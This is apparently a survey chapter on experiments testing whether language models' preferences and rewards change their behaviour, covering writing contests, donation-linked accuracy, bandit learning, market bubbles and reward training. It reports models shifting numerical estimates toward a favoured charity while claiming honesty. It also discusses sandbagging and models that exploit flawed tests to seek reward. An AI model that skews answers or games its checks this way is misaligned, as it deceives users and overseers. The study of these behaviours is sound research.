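Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with consequences that could happen to a model, such as shutdown, deletion, more human oversight or, as a reward, free time. They tested eight models on six consequences. Severity affected the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations, but the researchers judged only five to be coherent trade-offs and found no trade-off in 26. The low count is partly due to the instructions, because a model that always picks 3, as the prompt tells it to,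 makes no trade-off even though its priorities are perfectly consistent.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, reran the original game with Gemma 2 9B, which almost always avoided pain, whatever its intensity. They steered the model as Cook and colleagues had done in the dictator game, using the difference between its activations on the pleasure and pain prompts. This shifted the balance between "2" and "3", so the model uses some representation of the feelings when it decides. But this doesn't show that it wants to avoid pain. Keeling and colleagues had already suggested that a model might represent how pain motivates people without being motivated itself, and use this when a task calls for imitating them.

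### Writing for a good cause

The points game only requires a model to name a digit, so it can't show whether anything makes the model work harder. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested that directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They used rankings they had fitted to seven models' choices between outcomes in four areas: religions, nationalities, animals and policies. In GPT-5.4 mini's animal ranking, for example, saving 60 humans was at the top and saving one cockroach was near the bottom.

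The models then entered a writing contest. The task was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the judges chose the model's entry as the best. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another on the same subject for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models compared the two entries in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided the winner. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and area, for a total of 8,400 comparisons.

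Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Chance would give 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

This result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better, if the judges couldn't recognise better writing, or if the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more contests. The table shows how often the first-named entry won, as a percentage of the comparisons that had a winner.

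| | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Appeal for maximum effort against none | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

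The models wrote better when the prompt appealed for effort, and the judges could detect the difference. Both entries in that comparison would have funded health care at a children's hospital, so only the appeal differed. Entries written for preferred outcomes did no better than entries written for the hospital without the appeal, winning 48.6% of comparisons. The models therefore still had room to improve when they wrote for outcomes they ranked highly.

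The models did respond to the sponsor when its cause was harmful, such as research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. They wrote worse entries for these causes than when the contest had no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Of the three extra contests, only this one tests how models respond to a consequence. The other two used an appeal for effort, which is an instruction, and the term "world-class", which describes a role.

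A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes in a pair generally didn't make the preferred side more likely to win. But in the tenth of pairs with the largest difference, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the policy outcomes, where the models seem to have done worse for policies they strongly disfavoured, such as mass deportation and a total ban on abortion, rather than better for their favourites. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

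The contest could still have missed a small effect, because the judges declared a tie in more than half of the main comparisons. But even at the upper end of the confidence interval, the effect of a preferred outcome would be only 3.6 percentage points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for an appeal for effort. The best hint of a real effect was in grant abstracts, which were about five words longer for the preferred outcome and 14 words longer after an appeal. The five-word difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of features the researchers compared.

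Zhou and Ackerman chose these writing tasks because an appeal for effort had improved the models' writing on them. A similar appeal did not raise scores on difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming, where the models were apparently already performing as well as they could. On one programming test, they solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred outcome and 57.3% for no outcome. These figures are weak evidence that preferences have no effect, because the appeal had not raised scores on that test either.

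### Objections to the contest

In an online discussion of the study, one reader suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes had changed the models' writing in the same kind of prompt, and that their reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is not conclusive, because a model trained to avoid helping with weapons might avoid it even in a story it doesn't believe, just as Claude 3 Opus refused the pain game "even hypothetically".

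Another reader wanted a more natural incentive, such as a student who needs to pass a class to start a career saving giant pandas. Ackerman answered that researchers have to balance realism against the risk of hinting at the behaviour they hope to see. Others asked about base models, which have had no training as assistants, and about people, but the study tested neither. We can't assume that human writers produce better essays for 1,000 strangers than for one, so it would be useful to test this.

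A reader also pointed to work by Nahum and colleagues, in which models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating. Ackerman replied that his study kept the task the same and changed only the outcome. He added that a model rating its motivation may partly be predicting how well it will do. The ratings give this some support. When models rated separate parts of their motivation, the answers fell into two groups, one for interest, challenge and value and the other for mastery and fear, and both groups helped predict the overall rating.

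### Favoured charities and correct answers

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap between advice and performance in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They had five unnamed frontier models choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and also rank 36 of the recipients directly. The rankings derived from the choices closely matched the direct rankings, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

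In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The models' recommendations closely followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This question is close to the original one, so it tests only slightly more than stated preferences. The models also refused to advise more often when they ranked the recipients low (0.57 to 0.83).

To test performance, the researchers told the models that a user was taking part in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named recipient. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third tended to do better for recipients it ranked low, and the other two showed no clear pattern.

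These correlations make the effect sound larger than it was. They measure how consistently accuracy rises with preference, however small the rise. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

Like accuracy, refusals varied by model. One model refused these questions more often for recipients it disliked, another refused more often for those it preferred, and a third showed no reliable pattern. The other two never refused. The reasons models gave for refusing were not always reliable. One model was more likely to object to cheating when the money would go to a less preferred recipient, even though the request was otherwise the same.

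Slama and colleagues found no reliable differences on longer tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity challenges. They compared only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, with five runs per task and recipient. If a model solves half of its tasks, chance alone could easily produce a gap between the two groups of about 4 percentage points on the 53 general tasks and 7 points on the 16 cybersecurity tasks. These tests could not have detected an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

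The researchers offer two explanations for the weak results. Training models to be helpful may have reduced how much their preferences affect their work for a user. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that produce consistent rankings but have little effect on behaviour. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate underperformance.

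### Estimates that move towards a good cause

Outcomes can have a much larger effect when they depend directly on an answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. They asked for the most accurate figure but also mentioned a bet. The user and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In another version, the researchers swapped the causes.

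The researchers set the threshold at the median of the model's own estimates without a bet. A model that ignored the bet should therefore land on the good side about half the time. They measured bias as

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had biases of about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, 0.16, with about 58% of its estimates favouring the good cause.

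In one example, the donation would go to the good cause if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. It first assumed 450 spots per giraffe, for a total of 54 million, then lowered the number to 400, 350 and finally 300, for a total of 36 million. It repeatedly described its figures as honest while doing this. Models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of the threshold with the worse outcome. Their preferences affected how much work they did, but the extra work went into moving the estimate across the threshold.

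Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet, even as their answers shifted. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more likely to write that they were aiming for the good cause.

A tendency to please the user could explain part of the bias. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. The bias also persisted when the researchers removed the bad cause or named UNICEF as the recipient, so it doesn't require a choice between a good cause and a bad one. It was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked.

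Weaker preferences can affect choices too. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated higher in separate conversations. They did so even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly.

### Persisting with a failed payment

An exploratory appendix to the same study comes closest to showing that models try harder for outcomes they like. The researchers asked three models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted each model's attempts before it stopped. They ran each condition 50 times and left out refusals.

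All three models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. The average number of attempts rose with the model's stated liking for the recipient, which was measured separately. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 16 recipients, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the result is fairly convincing for Claude, borderline for GPT-5.5 and weak for Gemini.

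Claude and Gemini persisted longest when they could choose the recipient, even compared with runs where the researchers assigned them the same recipients. In 68% of the runs where it had a choice, Gemini kept trying until the researchers stopped it after 300 turns, by which point it had made about 149 attempts. GPT-5.5 did not persist longer when it had a choice.

Low persistence could also be a mild form of refusal. GPT-5.5 refused to pay the Democratic National Committee in all 50 runs and the Chinese Communist Party in 16 of 50. Even with those 16 runs excluded, reluctance may have shortened the other 34. Persistence is also not the same as good work. In one run, Claude stopped after three failed attempts, explained that no money had left the wallet and asked how to proceed. Many users would prefer that to dozens more attempts.

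### Why preferences affect some behaviour and not other behaviour

Neither the strength of the moral contrast nor the use of different models fully explains why the two studies' results differ. The estimation task compared a good cause with a bad one, whereas the writing contest often compared saving many lives with saving few. The poor writing for harmful causes fits the idea that the contrast must be strong. But the prospect of benefiting UNICEF shifted estimates even without a bad cause to avoid, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than no outcome. Kimi K2.5 was tested in both studies and showed bias in its estimates but no reliable improvement in its writing.

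A more likely explanation is that preferences, like promised pay, affect a model's decisions more readily than the quality of its work. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that tracks which tasks it prefers. They added this direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for another's. The model then chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. The preference evidently helps cause the choice, but this doesn't show that the model would do the chosen task any better.

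On this account, the bitcoin result is less of an exception than it seems. After each error, the model decides whether to try again or stop, and a preference can tip that decision. A preference can also tip a model's decision about whether to revise its estimate of giraffe spots. When a model writes an essay, however, it makes no single decision about how good the essay will be.

The tasks also differ in how much extra work can affect the outcome. Changing an estimate from 41 million to 36 million can change the probability of a good donation from 0 to 1, while improving a paragraph raises the chance of winning a contest by an unknown and probably small amount. Even a model that cared about the outcome would therefore have less reason to work harder on the essay. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by promising the donation if the essay met a few demanding standards that the model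 could check itself.

The judges in the writing contest might also have missed improvements. They tended to prefer longer entries, and an appeal for effort made essays, abstracts and failure reports longer. It is less clear whether they would notice a better argument of the same length. But they did notice that translations improved after an appeal, most clearly in fluency and structure. Weak judging could hide a small effect of preferences on quality, but probably not one as large as the effect on estimates.

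Models may also have preferences about work itself. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. This is the best sign so far of something like an aversion to effort, although a habit of giving short answers to dull requests could produce the same choices. If the aversion is real, a sufficiently attractive outcome should persuade a model to accept a longer tedious task. Offering the top- and bottom-ranked outcomes from the writing contest in return for such tasks would test this, and the result would depend on the model's choice instead of a judge's view of quality.

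For now, a user who wants better writing has more reason to ask for it directly than to promise a donation. A user who wants an estimate is safer not telling the model what depends on the answer.

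## How models learn from rewards in context and in training

In most experiments so far, the prompt stated in advance what each action would earn. But agents often have to find this out by acting. A purchasing agent, for example, learns which supplier is reliable by ordering from several. To study this in a language model, experiments give it a feedback reward, a number added to its context after each action, and test whether its later choices improve.

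### Exploring and exploiting

Computer scientists study the simplest version of this problem with the multi-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with several arms. The player doesn't know each arm's average payoff and sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the player must choose between exploiting an arm that has paid well so far and exploring arms that might pay better.

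The usual measure of failure is regret, the points a player can expect to lose by not pulling the best arm every time. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a method to improve exploration, writes the regret over T rounds as

R = T × μ* − E[μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, μ(a₁) is the average payoff of the arm pulled in the first round, and E stands for the expected value.

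Suppose arm A gives 1 point 60% of the time and arm B gives 1 point 40% of the time. A greedy player tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the best average so far. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A gives nothing on its trial and B gives 1 point. The player then never pulls A again, because A's average is zero and B's will always be above zero. In that case, the player's regret over 100 rounds is 99 × 0.2 = 19.8 points.

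An algorithm called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") avoids the trap by giving each arm a bonus for uncertainty. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number on that arm. A neglected arm's bonus keeps growing. In the example, UCB1 would return to A in the seventh round even if B had paid every time.

### Early models stopped looking too soon

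In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy player. In more than 60% of its 20 runs of 500 rounds, it chose the best button only a handful of times and then never again. With some other combinations of model and prompt, the model pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the better ones.

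The only combination that worked well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and listed each button's average payoff instead of the raw history. GPT-4 failed without the averages, so part of the difficulty was keeping track of past results. A user can do this for the model in a simple game, but less easily in a complicated job.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for causes in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65% of the buttons on average, even when they reasoned first. With 20 buttons, they tried 45%. When the researchers filled a model's history with repetitions of one action, the smallest model chose that action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its payoff, while the largest did so only 14% of the time.

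Schmied and colleagues also found that the models reasoned correctly 87% of the time but still chose the greedy action in 64% of those cases. So a model can describe a good way to learn from its scores without following it.

### Better conclusions from poorly chosen evidence

Newer models explore much better in simple bandits, as long as the names of the options don't mislead them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 points on average. The models reasoned before choosing and saw the average payoff of each option, the same help that GPT-4 had needed. In one version, the options had random names such as "f4tjo5". In others, they were named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and "Highest" was either the best option or the worst.

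The table shows regret when the options were farm fields and each field always gave the same reward. A regret of 0 means choosing the best field every time, 0.5 the middle one and 1 the worst.

| | Random names | Accurate rank names | Misleading rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB1, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

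It is reasonable to try "Highest" first, because a name can be useful evidence. But relying on the name for so long isn't reasonable, because the payoffs were fixed and trying each field once would have revealed the best one. When the task was to recommend clothing, OLMo's regret with misleading rank names was 1.00, meaning it picked the worst option every time. Even Gemini could be misled on this task, and its regret rose to 0.56 when the names were descriptions whose value it had to judge from general knowledge.

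The models also explored much more when every payoff was reduced by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. This leaves the differences between the options unchanged, so UCB1 would play the same way. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models compare a reward with the scale they expect from their training text. This could be sensible in an agent that doesn't know the range of payoffs, since a loss on the first try is a hint that a better option is available. But it means a designer can change how much a model explores just by shifting every payoff by the same amount.

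*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested how readily DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 switch between two options. When both options were rewarded equally often, the models nearly always began with the one labelled X. With little randomness in sampling, they then switched after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded rounds. Switching so rarely doesn't reduce the expected reward when the options are equally good. When one option was better, the models chose it at least 95% of the time, which is close to ideal as long as the payoffs stay fixed. But an agent that tries the other option so rarely would be slow to notice if it improved.

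*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tests what longer reasoning adds by separating the gathering of evidence from its use. In the task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and each of the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then guesses which one is different. If button A lights up red on the first press, the probability that it is the different one rises from 25% to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%. If it lights up green, the probability falls to about 6%. The best policy is to press the available button that is currently most likely to be the different one. Pressing earns nothing, so the player never has to give up points to learn, unlike in a bandit task.

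A perfect player would be right 67.8% of the time. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, were each right about 61% of the time. Guiomar and colleagues then replaced each player's final answer with the best answer its evidence allowed, to measure how much the player lost from poor evidence and how much from poor conclusions. In the eight models they tested with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but every model chose its evidence less well than people did. A lack of thought doesn't fully explain the small gain in evidence, since one model, gpt-oss-20b, used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the sampling rounds, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer.

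### Markets where the right price is known

A market adds another difficulty, because each agent's payoff depends on what the others believe. Since the 1980s, economists have studied price bubbles with an experiment in which people often trade a share for much more than it is worth, even though they have all the information needed to value it. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with 20 copies of the same model in each market.

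Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each period with equal probability, cash earned 5% interest, and after 30 periods the experimenters bought back every share for 14. This made a share worth 14 throughout, since its average dividend of 0.7 a period equaled the interest on 14 units of cash.

In 19 markets with human traders, the average price had a mean squared error of about 430 relative to this value, a typical gap of about 21 units. The models' errors were far smaller, ranging from 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26 for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o at 0.8. Henning and colleagues call the models' behaviour generally "textbook-rational", but they classify only Claude and GPT-4o that way. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles followed by crashes, GPT-3.5's prices rose steadily, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering.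 When all six models traded in one market, a noticeable bubble formed in one of three runs.

Model traders can also respond sensibly to the return on their money. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Maresca had models bet on events while offering them other uses for their cash. When bets paid out in two years, the models put only 17% of their wealth into the market. When those bets earned interest in the meantime, they put in 62%, close to the 75% they put into bets that paid out in four days.

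The results for share prices depend heavily on the model. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used almost the same market, shortened to 20 periods, and found large bubbles with some models. The mean squared error was 114 for Llama 3.1 70B and 106 for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for DeepSeek V3.

### Forecasts that follow the trend

A price near 14 doesn't prove that the traders' expectations are rational. A rational forecaster uses all the information it has, so its error in one period shouldn't help predict its error in the next. Henning and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose prices were closest to 14, was one of the two models that failed this test most often. GPT-3.5 passed most often, although its forecasts were the least accurate on average.

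The models in the later study expected recent price changes to continue. A 10% price rise in the last period increased their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about 6 percentage points, even though the share's value never changed. Ouyang and Sui made the bubbles smaller with prompts that discouraged such biases and larger with prompts that encouraged them.

They also report a disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. This evidence is weaker because the researchers treated the shares that agents received at the start as if they had cost 14, which is also their true value. If an agent hadn't bought any more, selling at a gain therefore meant selling an overpriced share, as a rational trader should. The effect remained when they controlled for the agents' price forecasts, but this doesn't fully separate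 a disposition effect from rational selling.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested expectations more directly, in a market where six agents only forecast the price and earn more for accurate forecasts. The price depends on what they forecast for the next period:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, the value of the dividends, and if all six forecast 100, it is about 98. Optimistic forecasts therefore nearly come true when everyone shares them, and human groups usually drive the price to many times the value of the dividends. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, an earlier study of a similar market, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from rational expectations, though their strategies varied less than people's.

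Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of one model in each market. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. Four models, including OpenAI's o3, produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. The other seven produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. For example, GPT-4.1's prices averaged close to 60, but 81% of its agents made biased forecasts.

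Reasoning did not always bring prices closer to 60. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only with its reasoning switched on. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles require a model that can project an accelerating trend but cannot work out what the asset is worth.

The clearest sign of learning from scores came when one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini agent was placed in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. This was rational because agents earn more by predicting the market price accurately, even when that price is inflated. Gemini also tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 mini and a maximum of 1,300 for a perfect forecast. Gemini's adaptation also made the price swings larger. In markets with six different models, bubbles formed in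 about half of the runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own.

### How a training reward changes a model

Training rewards, unlike the earnings in these markets, change the model's weights. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and uses the rewards to adjust those probabilities.

Suppose a model chooses A or B with equal probability, and the training program scores A as 1 and B as 0, so the average score is 0.5. The program raises the probability of the model's choice if it scored above average and lowers it if it scored below. After one standard update with a learning rate of 1, A's logit is 0.5 higher than B's and the probability of A has risen from 50% to 62%, whichever option the model picked. After many updates, the model almost always picks A.

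No one offers the model anything during training. The training algorithm uses the score to calculate how to change the model's weights, and no prompt has to mention the score. In this respect, training is more like choosing which of a worker's habits to strengthen than like paying the worker.

Schmied and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to Gemma 2 models. The models wrote their reasoning and an action, and the program adjusted the probability of the whole text according to the payoff. The program subtracted 5 points if it could not find a valid action in the text, and it kept the new policy close to the original one. The trained models explored more and followed their own reasoning more often, but they still explored less well than they should have. The training rewards taught the models to make better use of the payoffs they saw in context.

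### Does training produce models that seek reward?

Training a model with a reward does not necessarily make it pursue that reward. For example, of three models trained to write programs that pass a set of tests, one might learn to write correct code, another to pass the tests by any means, and the third to get the highest training score. If the tests are sound, all three write the same programs and receive the same updates. Their behaviour differs only in unusual cases, such as when a test contains a mistake or a model can change its own score.

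The argument for expecting reward-seeking starts with those unusual cases. If the tests used in training contain mistakes, a model that exploits the mistakes scores higher than one that writes correct code, so training strengthens whatever led the model to exploit them. Training also covers many kinds of tasks, and a general strategy of finding out what earns points and doing that may work better than a separate habit for each task. A model that reasons can carry out this strategy explicitly.

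Some recent results are consistent with this. The 2025 method *e1* trained a model to reason for longer when the prompt offered more "points". He et al. (2026) trained a model to abstain more when the prompt set a higher accuracy target. Gemini 3 Flash changed its whole approach to forecasting when its earnings were poor. All three models can use a score, or a number that describes the scoring, to guide their behavior.

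However, training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, and simple habits are likely to appear before elaborate plans about scores. Once a habit earns high scores, training has little left to correct. Many models also never see their training scores, which makes them less likely to learn to aim at those scores.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this side. Its heavily penalised model learned to decline even the problems it had always solved. A model trying to maximise its score would have answered them. The finding in *Artificial Effort* (2026) that promised pay didn't work is weaker evidence, because a model could be strongly motivated by its training score and not at all by imaginary dollars.

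None of these experiments shows a model pursuing its training reward as a goal. The models in *e1* and in He and colleagues' study learned to respond to a number because doing so had earned high scores, and that response could itself be a habit. A more direct test would convince a trained model that the next scores will reward something that neither the user nor its earlier training favoured. Its behaviour should change if it seeks reward, but not if it has only learned habits from training. Until such tests give a clear answer, it is safer to assume that a training reward predicts a model's behaviour well in situations like those in training and poorly elsewhere.

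### Teaching GPT-4o two utility functions

Lu and colleagues tried to give a model a definite goal, which makes it possible to check how much of it the model learned. They used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. It adjusts the model's weights to make a set of written example answers more likely. But it raises the same question of whether a model learns the objective or only the pattern of the answers.

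They began with GPT-4o's behaviour in three games. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that choice before responding. In the trust game, an investor can hand over money, which grows, and the recipient can return some of it or keep it all. In their ultimatum game, the proposer offers either an equal or an unequal split. The researchers then made a self-interested version and a moral version of GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of players who chose each action.

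| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Invest | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Return money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Propose an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

GPT-4o cooperated far more than people and responded less to the payoffs. Betraying a cooperative partner paid 90. When the payoff for mutual cooperation rose from 45 to 75, the share of people who returned cooperation rose from 15% to 40%, while GPT-4o's share rose from 90% to 100%. Lu and colleagues interpret such results as insensitivity to incentives.

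That conclusion isn't the only one possible, because GPT-4o's steady cooperation could also come from a strong preference for equality. In the game with the payoff of 45, a player who betrays a cooperative partner gets 90 points and leaves the partner with 10. The player gains 45 points but ends up 80 ahead. A player who counts each point of lead as a loss of more than about 0.56 points will therefore return cooperation, both in this game and in the other five versions. The researchers estimate this weight at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. However, a fixed rule of cooperating whenever possible would produce the same behavior. The model did respond to payoffs in one case, accepting 96% of unequal splits that gave it 20 points but only 54% of those that gave it 15.

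To create the two new versions, the researchers wrote 400 solved prisoner's dilemmas for each. The self-interested solutions maximise the player's own expected payoff. The moral ones maximise

U = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given how others are likely to play) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

with κ = 0.5. The second term expresses the idea, associated with Immanuel Kant, that one should act as one would want everybody to act.

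Each solution shows the calculation. In one example with a self-interested player, mutual cooperation gives each player 81 and mutual defection gives each 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The example assumes that 28% of partners cooperate after a cooperative first move and 11% cooperate after a defection. Cooperating first has an expected payoff of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, and defecting first has one of 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. The player should therefore cooperate when moving first, but defect when moving second.

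The self-interested version learned the second half of this lesson perfectly but applied the first half too widely, always cooperating when it moved first, even when its stated beliefs made this a bad choice. Given those beliefs, cooperating in the game with the payoff of 45 was worth about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues think it may have cooperated too often because their examples included many games in which cooperating first was best.

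The new objective transferred only partly to the other two games. In the trust game, the self-interested version returned money 55% of the time, whereas a selfish recipient would keep everything. In the ultimatum game, it always rejected an offer of 15 points, although rejection left it with only 10. Plain GPT-4o accepted that offer about half the time, so training for self-interest moved the model further from maximising its payoff in this game.

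### What the training did to prices

Lu and colleagues then put pairs of models in charge of two competing firms for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. With these demand curves, two firms that each maximise their own profit in a single round would charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other included a reminder that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

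| | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered prices, which is good for buyers, but the results don't match the utility functions the models were supposed to have learned. If both firms charge the average prices in the first column, two copies of GPT-4o together earn about 66 a round, while two copies of the self-interested version earn only about 62, even though the prompt stressed profit.

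The moral version's prices are harder to explain. Its utility function counts only the firm's own profit, calculated partly as if the rival charged the same price. Both firms would earn more if they raised their prices together from 1.47, so the function favours prices above that level. Yet the moral version charged 1.44 when the prompt mentioned undercutting. Lu and colleagues see its low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, but those preferences would have to include buyers' interests, which the function leaves out. The model may instead have learned a looser idea of what a moral seller would do. With only three runs for each pair and prompt, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

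### Reasoning models and cooperation

Lu and colleagues also tested two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on the three games without fine-tuning. The models' cooperation was near zero in every role except responder in the ultimatum game, where they still accepted unequal splits. A selfish player who expects others to be selfish should behave this way. The models also predicted little cooperation, so their stated beliefs fit their actions better than GPT-4o's did.

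The comparison can't show that reasoning caused the change, because these models also differ from GPT-4o in size and the rest of their training. Other reasoning models are more generous. GPT-5.1, for example, gave away nearly half of the smallest stake in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game. A better test would be to play the same games with one model's reasoning switched on and off, as Saxena and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B.

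Selfish play does not always earn more. In the sequential prisoner's dilemmas, two players who both defect get between 15 and 30 points each, while two copies of GPT-4o would usually get between 45 and 75 by cooperating.

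## How wording, memorised experiments and sampling distort the evidence

GPT-4o's cooperation in these games might come from its own preferences, from training data about how people play, or from the way the researchers described the choice. The same doubt applies to almost every experiment on incentives, because the reward is only one of many things in a prompt that can change the answer.

### Copying people

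Some researchers use language models because the models imitate people. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning compare them with *Homo economicus*, the imaginary rational person of economic theory. Economists give this person money, information and preferences, and deduce what he will do. Horton and his co-authors propose giving a language model, or *Homo silicus*, the same things and observing what it does. They argue that its answers are likely to resemble people's because developers train models to respond as people would, and because the training text includes everyday talk about shopping, bargaining and job offers as well as much of published social science. They recommend such simulations mainly as cheap pilot studies, whose results researchers still have to confirm with people.

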